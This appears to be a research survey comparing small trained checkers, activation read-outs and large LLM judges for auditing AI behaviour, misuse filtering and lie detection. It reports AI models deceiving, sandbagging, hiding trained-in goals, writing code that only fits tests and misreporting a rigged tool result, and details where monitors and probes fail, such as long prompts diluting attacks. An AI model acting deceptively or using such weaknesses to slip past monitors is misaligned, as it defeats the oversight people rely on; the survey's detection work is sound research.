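Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, made much more extensive use of worked examples. They used a deliberately difficult set of 75 news and encyclopaedia articles, each with ten summaries in which people had marked the errors. Their method, FaithJudge, gives a judge nine annotated summaries of an article and asks it to assess the tenth. The table gives each judge's balanced accuracy with the best of three zero-shot prompts and with FaithJudge.

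| Judge | Zero-shot | With nine annotated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 68.8% | 84.0% |

Without examples, the best judge scored only slightly higher than HHEM, a trained detector with 110 million parameters that scored 66.7%. The strongest judges scored far higher than HHEM once they were given examples. Size alone doesn't explain which judges benefited, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen gained 14 points and the similar-sized Llama gained nothing.

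Most of the researchers worked at Vectara, the company that makes HHEM, so they had little commercial reason to find that a large judge does better. But FaithJudge has an advantage that wouldn't carry over to a new document. Different models tend to make similar mistakes about the same article, so the annotated summaries may already point out the error in the summary being judged. The study also doesn't test a small checker trained on those annotations, which would be the equivalent test for small instruments.

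### How 2026 models compare

GPT-4 and o1 are long out of date, but newer judges don't score much higher than the trained checkers. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard as of November 2026 and also tests a current frontier model, which it doesn't name. The table combines these figures with older ones that Ye and colleagues collected, all on the benchmark's test claims.

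| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FactCG, trained for this task | 0.4 billion | 75.6% |
| MiniCheck, trained for this task | 7 billion | 77.4% |
| nimble-v4, decision model | 9 billion | 77.8% |
| nimble-v4-max, decision model | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | undisclosed | 75.9% |
| Frontier model of 2026, prompted | undisclosed | 79.6% |

Decision models, a new type of model, take a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer without writing any text. They fall between large judges and small purpose-built instruments because they are built for one kind of output but not for one subject. The frontier model's score comes from about a tenth of the test claims, so its last decimal means little. Still, a 27-billion-parameter model matches it, and a 0.4-billion-parameter model is only four points behind.

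Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a commercial decision model whose size they don't give. On 495 claims, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8% and Jev 73.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Jev cost about five cents per thousand claims and GPT-6 Astra about nine dollars. Both scores look low next to the leaderboard, where Jev scores 78.7%, so this sample of claims was probably harder or unlucky.

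Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, and GPT-6 Astra accepted 28. Hobbs and Hinson found the same pattern with two other commercial decision models, which caught about 67% of unsupported claims, compared with 80% for the frontier model. The decision models offset this by wrongly rejecting fewer supported claims. For catching false reports, the missed unsupported claims matter more than the tie in balanced accuracy. The problem may be fixable, since a decision model returns a probability and its user can require more than 50% before accepting a claim.

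The comparison may also understate what GPT-6 Astra can do. It was prompted to give only a verdict, and at the low effort setting it did no hidden reasoning on 407 of the 495 claims. Raising the effort setting added only 0.3 points, but Do Rosario and Atef didn't test prompting the model to reason.

A larger judge can do worse than a smaller one. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues gave prompted judges 300 real-world claims with fixed evidence. A judge with 9 billion parameters got 186 right, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family got 156. The bigger models abstained much more often, and when they did give a verdict, it was no more reliable. Asking the 9-billion-parameter judge five times and taking a majority vote raised its total to 196.

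These results also allow for using cheap and expensive models together. Hobbs and Hinson's two decision models were right 98.7% of the time when both were confident that the source supported a claim, which settled a fifth of all claims without the frontier model. It's less clear that confidence is useful for choosing which of the remaining claims to send to a frontier model. In a test by do Rosario and Atef, sending Jev's less confident verdicts to GPT-6 Astra matched its accuracy at a third of the cost, but sending the same share of claims at random did just as well.

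### Why small checkers do well at this

The checker uses the same document as a person labelling the claim, and that document contains all the evidence. A small model therefore doesn't need wide knowledge of the world or have to guess about events the document doesn't describe. In many cases it only has to match a claim to a sentence or two.

Small models fall behind large ones when the verdict requires reasoning. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that Jev was within three points of GPT-6 wherever the verdict could be read off the text, but further behind on mathematics, code and logic. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports scores of 78.6% for Jev and 93.1% for GPT-6 on JudgeBench, a test of judges. Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck trailed o1 most on claims that required several steps of reasoning. They narrowed the gap by training on synthetic examples of such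 claims, so part of the weakness came from the training data.

Short claims help too. One of the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets pairs full-length news articles with summaries several sentences long, and a bad summary often has only one wrong detail. The six leading systems on the leaderboard score between 63.9% and 67.8% on this dataset, while the unnamed frontier model scored 75.0% on a sample of it. One of the decision models caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which they sell, caught 33, often because it read the summary one sentence at a time. With only 57 such summaries, the margins of error are wide, but a frontier model's advantage seems to grow when a longer text contains a single error.

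Finally, MiniCheck's method can produce as many labelled pairs as the budget allows, and labelling them takes almost no extra work because deleting a sentence changes the answer.

### Treating the tool-call log as the document

We can treat whether an agent acted as it said as a source-checking problem by giving a checker the agent's tool-call log as the document and its report as a list of claims. The document then contains the evidence, which is the condition that matters most. Nothing in the results on LLM-AggreFact suggests that a small checker could tell from the report alone whether the agent did what it said, or that it could detect a chatbot's insincere flattery, for which there is no document to supply.

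But logs differ from news articles. The synthetic documents used to train MiniCheck averaged fewer than 200 words, and Tang and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't test claims whose pieces of evidence are far apart or spread over several documents. MiniCheck accepts a claim if any one document supports it, and this rule fails on logs.

Users of agents want to check claims about "all" and "none", but a small checker can get both wrong when a log is too long for it and has to be split. Suppose we cut a log of fifty file reads into five parts with ten reads each. No single part supports the claim "I read all fifty files", so an honest report fails. If the agent also ran one script, four of the five parts contain no trace of it and seem to support the claim "I ran no scripts", so a false report passes.

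A script can remove this difficulty by counting the reads and writing a one-line statement such as "the agent opened 38 of 50 files". The checker then compares two short texts, which is close to what small checkers already do well. Smyth and colleagues divided the work this way in their file-review study, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the reader. A small trained checker might do as well in that role.

Reports are easy to split into short claims. When Ye and colleagues used the 0.6-billion-parameter model to split them instead of the 30-billion-parameter one, their small checker's accuracy on LLM-AggreFact fell by only 0.1 points. But some short claims are hard to check. A log can confirm "I ran the tests", but checking "I fixed the race condition" requires understanding the code, and Jev did worse than GPT-6 on code. The false "infinite scroll" claim that Yang and colleagues found also requires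 understanding the code.

Checking a report's claims one by one also misses omissions, such as a failure to mention twelve unread files. Catching these would require reversing the check, so that the report is the source document and a statement from the log, such as "the agent left twelve files unread", is the claim. If the report doesn't support that statement, the agent has failed to disclose it.

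Labelled reports are scarce. Yang and colleagues' collection has 435, compared with the 28,000 examples used to build FaithLens. But MiniCheck's method of making data should also work for reports. If the entries for three files are deleted from the log of an honest report, the statement "I read every file" becomes false without anyone having to label it. The deletion has to be thorough, because later entries may quote the missing files and reveal that they were read.

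Data made this way would also avoid the weakness in the auditor's training data, where the wording of a statement could reveal its label. When the same report appears once with a full log and once with a shortened one, a classifier can only determine the label by comparing the report with the log.

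## Small read-outs of a large model's internal activity

A model's internal activity can sometimes be used to tell a false statement from a true one when the text alone can't. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied two language models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have the goal, so its denial was a lie and the other model's was honest. With the models' written reasoning removed, a read-out of their internal activity separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

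These read-outs have thousands or millions of fitted parameters, but the model they read from can have hundreds of billions, so it isn't obvious whether their success is evidence for small instruments or large ones.

### From activity to a score

To build a simple read-out, researchers run labelled texts through a model, called the host, without changing its parameters. They choose one layer and average its lists of numbers over all the tokens in a text, which gives a single list, r. They then fit a linear classifier to the labels:

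score = σ(w · r + b)

The vector w contains one weight for each number in the list, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing w and b so that texts labelled dishonest score close to 1 and those labelled honest score close to 0.

Suppose a host produced only two numbers per token, and a three-token reply gave (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 1). The average is (2, 1). If w is (1.5, −1) and b is −1, the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the score is σ(1), or 0.73. Real hosts produce many more numbers per token. Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, produces 4,096 at each layer, so a read-out of one layer has 4,097 fitted parameters, the 4,096 weights in w plus b.

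The classifier uses whatever separates the labels, which may not be honesty. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier read-outs that were trained to separate true statements from false ones but misclassified the negations of their training examples.

A read-out can use the internal activity of the audited model itself or of a separate model that only reads the audited model's text. The audited model's activity can contain information that never reaches the text, such as a goal instilled in training. Reading it also adds almost no computation, because the model is already running. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer has if the model is closed.

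A separate host works on any model's output, but it has to process the text from scratch and can use only what the text reveals. It could do no better than chance at identifying which of the two identical denials was the lie. The 146-million-parameter auditor is a separate host because it processes other models' replies.

### Small hosts imitating a large judge

Li and colleagues used separate hosts to test their hypothesis that evaluating takes less capacity than generating. They argue that a model has to plan and keep track of a long text to write it, but can recognise many errors from local cues already present in its middle layers. A small model may therefore contain the evidence for a good verdict but fail to give one when prompted.

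Llama 3 8B answered mathematics and science questions from three datasets, and DeepSeek-V3 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on consistency with the question, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy. The read-outs had to predict either the exact rating or only whether it was high (4 or 5) or low. The table shows the published F1 scores as percentages, averaged over the five qualities and three datasets.

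| Host | Exact rating, prompted | Exact rating, read-out | High or low, prompted | High or low, read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 18 | 52 | 52 | 78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | 49 | 46 | 78 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18 | 53 | 52 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 51 | 58 | 78 |

Always answering "low" would score about 45 on the simpler task, so most of the prompted models extracted almost no useful information from the answers. The read-outs did far better, and using a host model thirteen times larger did not improve them.

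This doesn't show that a read-out can match a large judge's accuracy, because a read-out that copied DeepSeek-V3's mistakes would be scored as correct. A more independent test used the Qwen3 1.7B read-outs to select training data for another model. That model performed about as well as when it was trained on data selected by DeepSeek-V3, and better in both cases than when it was trained on randomly selected data.

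The read-outs also transferred poorly between datasets. When Li and colleagues fitted the Qwen3 1.7B read-outs on one mathematics dataset and tested them on the other, the average score on the high-or-low task fell from 80 to 46, about the same as always answering "low". The test sets had only 17 to 142 answers each, so the differences between hosts in the table mean little.

Prompting is a weak baseline here because the read-outs had labelled examples and the prompted models didn't. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned all of Qwen3 0.6B on the same labels, and it averaged only 50 on the high-or-low task. But they typically had fewer than 100 examples per rating, which is very few for adjusting hundreds of millions of parameters. The earlier *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) found that fine-tuned models scored 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points higher than read-outs on two question-answering datasets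 and 1.7 points lower on a third. The main advantage of read-outs may therefore be that they need few labels.

### Read-outs for Gemini

Google uses read-outs in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These read-outs don't measure behavioural faithfulness, but the research behind them is a useful comparison because it tested a read-out of Gemini 2.5 Flash against the same model prompted as a judge. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) scored each instrument with a weighted error rate that penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. They trained all but one of the read-outs below on short prompts and also tested them on prompts of up to around a million tokens.

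| Instrument | Weighted error | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.0% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Read-out, average over all tokens | 6.2% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Read-out, highest-scoring stretch | 2.6% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
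| Read-out, trained on long prompts | 2.4% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The simple averaging read-out missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because the harmless tokens far outnumbered the attack's tokens in the average. Suppose each of an attack's 100 tokens scores 5 and each of 900,000 tokens of harmless code scores −1. The attack averages 5 on its own, but the attack and code together average −0.999, almost the same as the code alone.

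Kramár and colleagues fixed this by scoring windows of ten tokens and keeping the highest score. That risks false alarms instead, since a million tokens are likelier to include one stray high score, and a related design flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. Long inputs are a problem for the small prompted model, Flash Lite, too, which missed more than half of the long attacks.

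The better read-outs come close to the prompted models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their designs outperforms all the language models, but in their results it has an error of 2.5% and beats only Flash Lite. The margins of error are too wide to rank the best instruments with confidence. When prompted Flash handled only the 8% of prompts on which the read-out's result was least certain, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

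Read-outs were far better than prompts on the same small hosts in Li and colleagues' study, but the two are close on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a capable host may be able to state most of what a read-out could extract from it.

### Read-outs and text judges on deception

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, ran the largest recent comparison on deception. They built a collection of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model has reason to believe is false, and trained read-outs on it. They then tested the read-outs on AI agents doing a legitimate task, some of which also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the read-outs' scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

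| | Best read-out, AUROC | Best text judge, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, 14 scenarios | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena, 628 main tasks | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The difference is larger at the strict thresholds a real monitor would need. When false alarms were limited to 1% of innocent steps, the best read-out of Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than Kimi K3, a large open-weight model prompted as a judge.

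However, the judges saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt, while the read-out used the activity of the agent that had received the instructions. Some of the read-out's lead could therefore come from this extra access, or from detecting the instructions themselves, which would again measure exposure. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted the innocent early steps of the same sessions as negatives, which limits how much detecting the instructions could help. The judges also had no training examples. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than the best open-weight judges because their providers blocked many of the requests, so the comparison doesn't show what a frontier judge could do with unrestricted access.

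In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute report much worse results for read-outs. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as deliberately poor performance on mathematics questions in English, and to deny it when asked. A read-out averaged over the reply had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested, but only 0.52 on the trained-in lies. Another, which used the model's activity as it answered "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. GPT-5.5 Pro, prompted as a judge with access to the model's reasoning, scored 0.82.

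That judge had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies where the written reasoning showed that the model knew the truth. The read-outs also failed partly because their threshold, set on ordinary conversations, misclassified too many cases. Both still ranked the cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained-in lies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later used seven of these models, plus one of their own, and their best-performing design, a read-out with 7.6 million fitted parameters, had a median AUROC of 0.908. The hosts again had 27 billion parameters, so the improvement probably came from more varied training data and a read-out that combined several layers. But a much simpler method did equally well on this task. Asking the host whether it had been truthful, then comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", produced a median AUROC of 0.913.

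All of these read-outs are meant to detect statements the model believes are false, which covers only part of behavioural faithfulness. An agent that loses track during a long job may report that it read all fifty files when it did not, with no internal sign that the report is false. A perfect lie detector would not flag the report, although the tool-call log would show the error. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that what a model represents as true can depend on context. They trained one model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. Their read-out caught 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of those to users on the free tier, where the model behaved normally.

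### Does the host have to be large?

Several studies report that read-outs work better on larger hosts, though the size of the effect varies enormously:

- Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, fitted read-outs to models arguing for right and wrong answers. With a host of 1.5 billion parameters they did no better than chance. With 7 billion or more they were right 70–80% of the time, and over 90% on a version trained to reason.
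- Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, got an AUROC of 0.981 from a host with only 1 billion parameters. A host with 70 billion raised it to 0.995.
- Hollinsworth and colleagues tested nine hosts from three families, and every read-out did far worse on the smallest host in each family that had more than one size. The wording of the follow-up question changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 on a host with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on related hosts with 9 billion or more.
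- Cooney and colleagues tested 31 hosts with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. On prompted lies, read-outs were more accurate when the host scored higher on a general index of capability.

In these studies the host is also the model telling the lies, so a larger host changes the behaviour as well as the instrument. Better results with larger hosts therefore don't establish that larger models represent honesty more clearly. Cooney and colleagues' judge was GPT-5.5 Pro throughout and never used the host's activity, yet it also did better on more capable models. Some of the improvement must therefore come from differences in the lies rather than from richer internal activity. Capable models are probably more likely to know the right answer and to lie consistently when told to. Boxo and colleagues found a difference of this kind, with 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses counting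 as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest.

Li and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the same answers to separate hosts of different sizes, and the larger hosts had no advantage. But their hosts had at most 8 billion parameters, and the task was to imitate ratings of visible text, so the result doesn't show how large a host has to be to represent its own dishonesty.

A read-out is a small addition for an AI company that already runs a model with 397 billion parameters. The simplest one that Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted to Qwen3.5-397B has 24,582 parameters across six layers, about one for every 16 million in the model, and the most complex has 7.3 million. Extra complexity seldom made much difference on large models. The exception was Kimi K3, where the AUROC rose from 0.89 with the simplest design to 0.98 with the two designs that combined information across many tokens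 and layers.

But the host does nearly all the computation before such a read-out is applied, so the read-out's success isn't evidence that a small model can judge honesty. Without access to the host, an outside auditor couldn't reproduce the result using 24,582 parameters and a transcript. Claims about small standalone instruments need evidence from small separate hosts, such as those of Li and colleagues or the 146-million-parameter auditor.

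### Translating activity into text

Some instruments that use internal activity aren't small. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a method from Anthropic that turns a model's activity into readable text. One language model converts the activity at a single token into a short description, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, and the trained systems recover 60–80% of the variation in the activity.

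This method needs no labelled examples of dishonesty, so it can reveal things that nobody thought to look for, whereas an ordinary read-out detects only what it was fitted to detect. Its disadvantage is size, since both language models start as copies of the audited model, although the one that reconstructs the numbers keeps only the layers up to the one under study. The descriptions also need interpreting. To measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and gave the descriptions to a prompted judge.

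The descriptions also contain many false claims. They are more reliable about general themes than about details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suggest using the descriptions to form hypotheses about a model's behaviour, then testing them with other methods.

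One of Anthropic's cases is a clear failure of behavioural faithfulness. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result. They referred to deception only at the token where Claude gave the answer, which the researchers took as a sign that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate method of tracing influences inside the model supported the account of the precomputed answer. A script comparing the tool's output with the reply would have caught the mismatch with very little compute, but it couldn't have shown where 491 came from.

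## Specialists and general models on behaviour they were not trained to detect

Auditing a new model means looking for failures that nobody has labelled yet. The case for large judges should be strongest here, because prompting a judge doesn't require the labelled examples that a trained classifier needs.

A classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar material depends on what has changed. The 146-million-parameter auditor's read-out kept much of its accuracy on generators outside its training data, but the traits and the type of question stayed the same. Detecting a new kind of behaviour is harder, and studies of behavioural faithfulness rarely test it, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

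### Fine-tuned judges outside their own task

In 2024, whether a language model could judge at all seemed to depend on its size. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had nine models answer 400 trivia questions, then compared 13 automatic judges with people who marked the same answers. Two judges were simple text matches and the others were language models, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to GPT-4 Turbo. The task was easy because the judges had the correct answers to compare with, and the human markers almost always agreed with each other.

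Only GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters agreed very well with people. They scored in the high 0.80s on Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa, compared with 0.96 between people and 0.59 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. JudgeLM, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for judging, scored below these three.

Weaker judges did much better at ranking the nine models. A text match that looked for the correct answer anywhere in the response scored only 0.64 on Scott's pi, yet its ranking correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking. An instrument that makes similar mistakes about every model can still put the models in the right order. But a correct ranking doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular report is false, and the ranking itself fails when the mistakes vary between models, as they did with Young's text patterns.

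*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) offers an explanation for why fine-tuning didn't produce good general judges. A judge fine-tuned on one task with one prompt template became, in effect, a classifier for that task. A DeBERTa classifier did about as well as judges built on general language models, which suggests that the fine-tuned judges used little of their general ability. This is a good reason to use the small classifier for measuring one known behaviour. In an audit, a fine-tuned judge can mislead because it still accepts any prompt and so can look more general than it is.

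Work from 2025 and 2026, including *Judge's Verdict*, *SLMJury* and *FaithLens*, has weakened the link between model size and judging quality. But although FaithLens succeeded on new material, it was tested only on the task it was trained for, so the 2024 warning about fine-tuning still stands.

### Screening harmful requests

Companies that deploy chatbots often use a filter to detect requests for harmful help. They can buy a product made for this or prompt a general model to do it. These filters don't measure behavioural faithfulness, but they are the closest parallel, because researchers have tested many of both types on the same material, including requests users have disguised to get past a filter.

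Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared six general models with five specialised products on the BELLS benchmark. They simply asked the general models whether each request was harmful. The table averages the published scores for each type of system.

| | General models | Specialised products |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests detected | 82% | 36% |
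| Disguised harmful requests detected | 79% | 69% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 6% | 7% |

The study's headings for direct and disguised requests appear to be swapped, since its breakdown by type of harm fits only the opposite order. The table above reverses them.

Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting varied misuse requires general capabilities. General models did have an advantage in 2025, but it was much smaller than the averages suggest because of which specialised products were chosen for the comparison. Prompt Guard and LLM Guard detected 55% and 80% of the disguised requests but less than 5% of the direct ones, as expected of tools that detect disguise rather than harm. The best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, was itself a prompted GPT-3.5. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model that Meta made for content moderation, is a fairer comparison. It detected about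 63% of direct harmful requests, while every general model detected at least 75%.

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, ran a larger comparison, with 28 systems in the conference version and 33 in the current one. They mostly tested each specialised system only on the job it was made for. On direct harmful requests, three systems shared the lead, with no significant difference in detection between them:

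| | Type | Detected | Harmless flagged | Seconds per request | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.129 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.064 |
| Ministral, 3 billion parameters | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.029 |

The gap on direct requests has therefore closed, at least among the best systems, but only partly because products have improved. The 2025 study left out some existing specialists, including IBM's Granite Guardian. A recent version of Granite Guardian detected 93.1% in the new test. The new test is also easier because it excludes borderline requests.

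The median specialised system is about five times faster than the median general model. It is less clear whether specialised systems are cheaper. Waibl and colleagues reported in their conference abstract that they were about ten times cheaper, but the current version finds that cost depends more on how a model is run than on its type. Qwen3Guard, for example, costs $0.129 per thousand requests when it handles them one at a time and $0.004 in batches. Specialised systems are not always smaller, either. Qwen3Guard has more than twice as many parameters as Ministral, a general model.

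Ministral originally scored higher, detecting about 97% of harmful requests in the first run and leading by a wide margin. Waibl and colleagues were suspicious because a related Mistral model had written the synthetic requests, so they had another model paraphrase them. Ministral's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. Ministral had apparently benefited from some resemblance between the test material and its own writing. The same effect could inflate the score of any judge, large or small, that assesses text written by a related model.

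### Disguised requests and false alarms

General models keep a clear advantage on disguised requests, mainly because they raise fewer false alarms. Waibl and colleagues disguised both harmful and harmless requests and labelled each by what it asked for, however it was worded. The median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of the disguised harmless requests, compared with 14.2% for the median general model. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, flagged 95.3% of the disguised harmful requests but also 81.9% of the harmless ones. It was responding mostly to the disguise, much as the auditor responded to traces of a trait prompt in replies that didn't show the trait.

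General models have the advantage here, but the median one took 37 times as long as the median specialised detector, and closed frontier models cost ten to a hundred times as much.

Waibl and colleagues also compared older or smaller general models with newer or larger ones from the same family and concluded that greater capability reduces false alarms rather than misses. The table adds an AUROC calculated from their figures.

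| | Harmful detected | Harmless flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 74.4% | 29.3% | 0.73 |
| Ministral 14B | 68.3% | 9.7% | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 25.6% | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% | 0.87 |

A model that had become more reluctant to flag requests would raise fewer false alarms but also miss more attacks, which could explain the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In the other two pairs, false alarms fell by far more than detection did, so the larger Ministral and the newer Sonnet are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more reluctant to flag requests. The model family matters at least as much, since Anthropic's and Mistral's models detected 13 to 16 percentage points fewer attacks than OpenAI's.

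Specialists did better than general models on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system will read. PIGuard detected 92.1% of these cases and flagged 0.3% of harmless text, while no general model detected more than 69.2%. However, Waibl and colleagues prompted the general models to judge whether the text was harmful, not whether it contained planted instructions, and they acknowledge that a more suitable prompt might narrow the gap.

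### A small judge trained on insecure code

A 2026 experiment tested more directly whether a small judge can recognise misbehaviour in a field its training data didn't cover. It relied on the finding that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

The researcher trained one copy of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 5,000 examples of insecure code and another on 5,000 examples of secure code. The judge, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, was trained on different examples from the same collection, labelled 100 for insecure and 0 for secure. Both Gemma 3 models then answered everyday questions, such as whether deli meat is safe during pregnancy if it looks fresh.

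The small judge gave higher misalignment scores to the answers from the insecure-code model, by a small but statistically significant margin. Neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor the original Gemma 2 model could tell the two models apart on these questions when prompted, so the small judge's ability came from its training. On coding tasks, the small judge and Sonnet did about equally well, identifying the insecure-code model in about 66% and 64% of paired comparisons respectively.

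This is good evidence that a small specialist can detect something a large judge misses on unfamiliar material. But the label records which model wrote an answer, not whether the answer was bad, so the test comes close to measuring exposure. The insecure-code model often gave acceptable advice and differed only in how it framed the risks. Sonnet's low scores for both models may therefore have been fair. The small judge would be more useful for checking whether a model has had bad training, and Sonnet for checking whether a particular answer is dangerous.

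The researcher's failed attempts show how easily a judge can learn the wrong distinction. An earlier judge was trained on answers from models whose own training included varying amounts of bad medical advice. It looked impressive at first, but it flagged a harmlessly fine-tuned model as often as a misaligned one, so it had learned to detect fine-tuning in general. In another attempt, adding good and bad medical advice to the code examples made the judge much worse on everyday questions.

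In the coding tasks, the small judge also missed a serious vulnerability of a type absent from its training examples, while Sonnet caught it. The judge had generalised from code to advice about pregnancy but not to another kind of flaw in code, which makes it hard to predict what such an instrument will miss. The experiment covered only one cause of misalignment and one audited model, which came from the same family as the judge.

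### Better tools for an auditing agent

A judge that scores answers is useful only if someone has already asked a revealing question. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested in *AuditBench* whether an AI agent could find such questions by itself. They planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 models, using four training methods per behaviour, and trained the models not to admit to it. Some of the behaviours are failures of behavioural faithfulness, such as inventing citations, or writing code that produces only the answers the tests expect and presenting it as a complete solution.

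The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses correct. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They generated up to 100 varied prompts at once, ran them all and returned the results to the agent. When the agent had to apply the same prompting techniques itself, its success rate was about 35%, no better than with ordinary conversation. The model that wrote the tools' prompts was also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the improvement didn't require a stronger model.

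Tools that read a model's internal activity were less useful overall. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, which had learned the behaviour from written descriptions of it. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a better result with text descriptions of internal activity, which they developed at Anthropic. On a separate auditing benchmark, agents with these descriptions outperformed the baselines, in some cases without access to the audited model's training data.

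A tool can provide good evidence without improving the audit. When agents audited the model that wrote code to fit the tests, a tool that reads internal activity pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. In their March summary, Sheshadri and colleagues report that agents often used an effective tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. Testing a tool on its own can therefore overstate how much it will help in an audit.

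### The small judge in an audit

The researcher who trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma judge ran into the same problem after giving it to AuditBench's agent, this time with Claude Sonnet as the investigator. The judge's training on code didn't carry over well enough to these models, so the researcher retrained it on 413 conversations, scored by Sonnet 4.5, from models with four of the hidden behaviours. On new conversations, the retrained judge's scores correlated with Sonnet's at 0.48, and it detected whether a hidden behaviour had appeared with an AUROC of 0.77.

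In a small trial with instructions to use the judge early, the success rate rose from 48% to 60%. The overall improvement disappeared when the researcher ran 25 audits per behaviour. What remained was a mixture of gains and losses:

| Hidden behaviour | In the judge's training data | Effect on the agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| Writes reward functions that a model can exploit | Yes | Significant improvement |
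| Secretly favours Russia's interests | Yes | Significant decline |
| Invents citations | Yes | +16 points, within the margin of error |
| Writes code that only fits the tests | No | −16 points, no clear effect |
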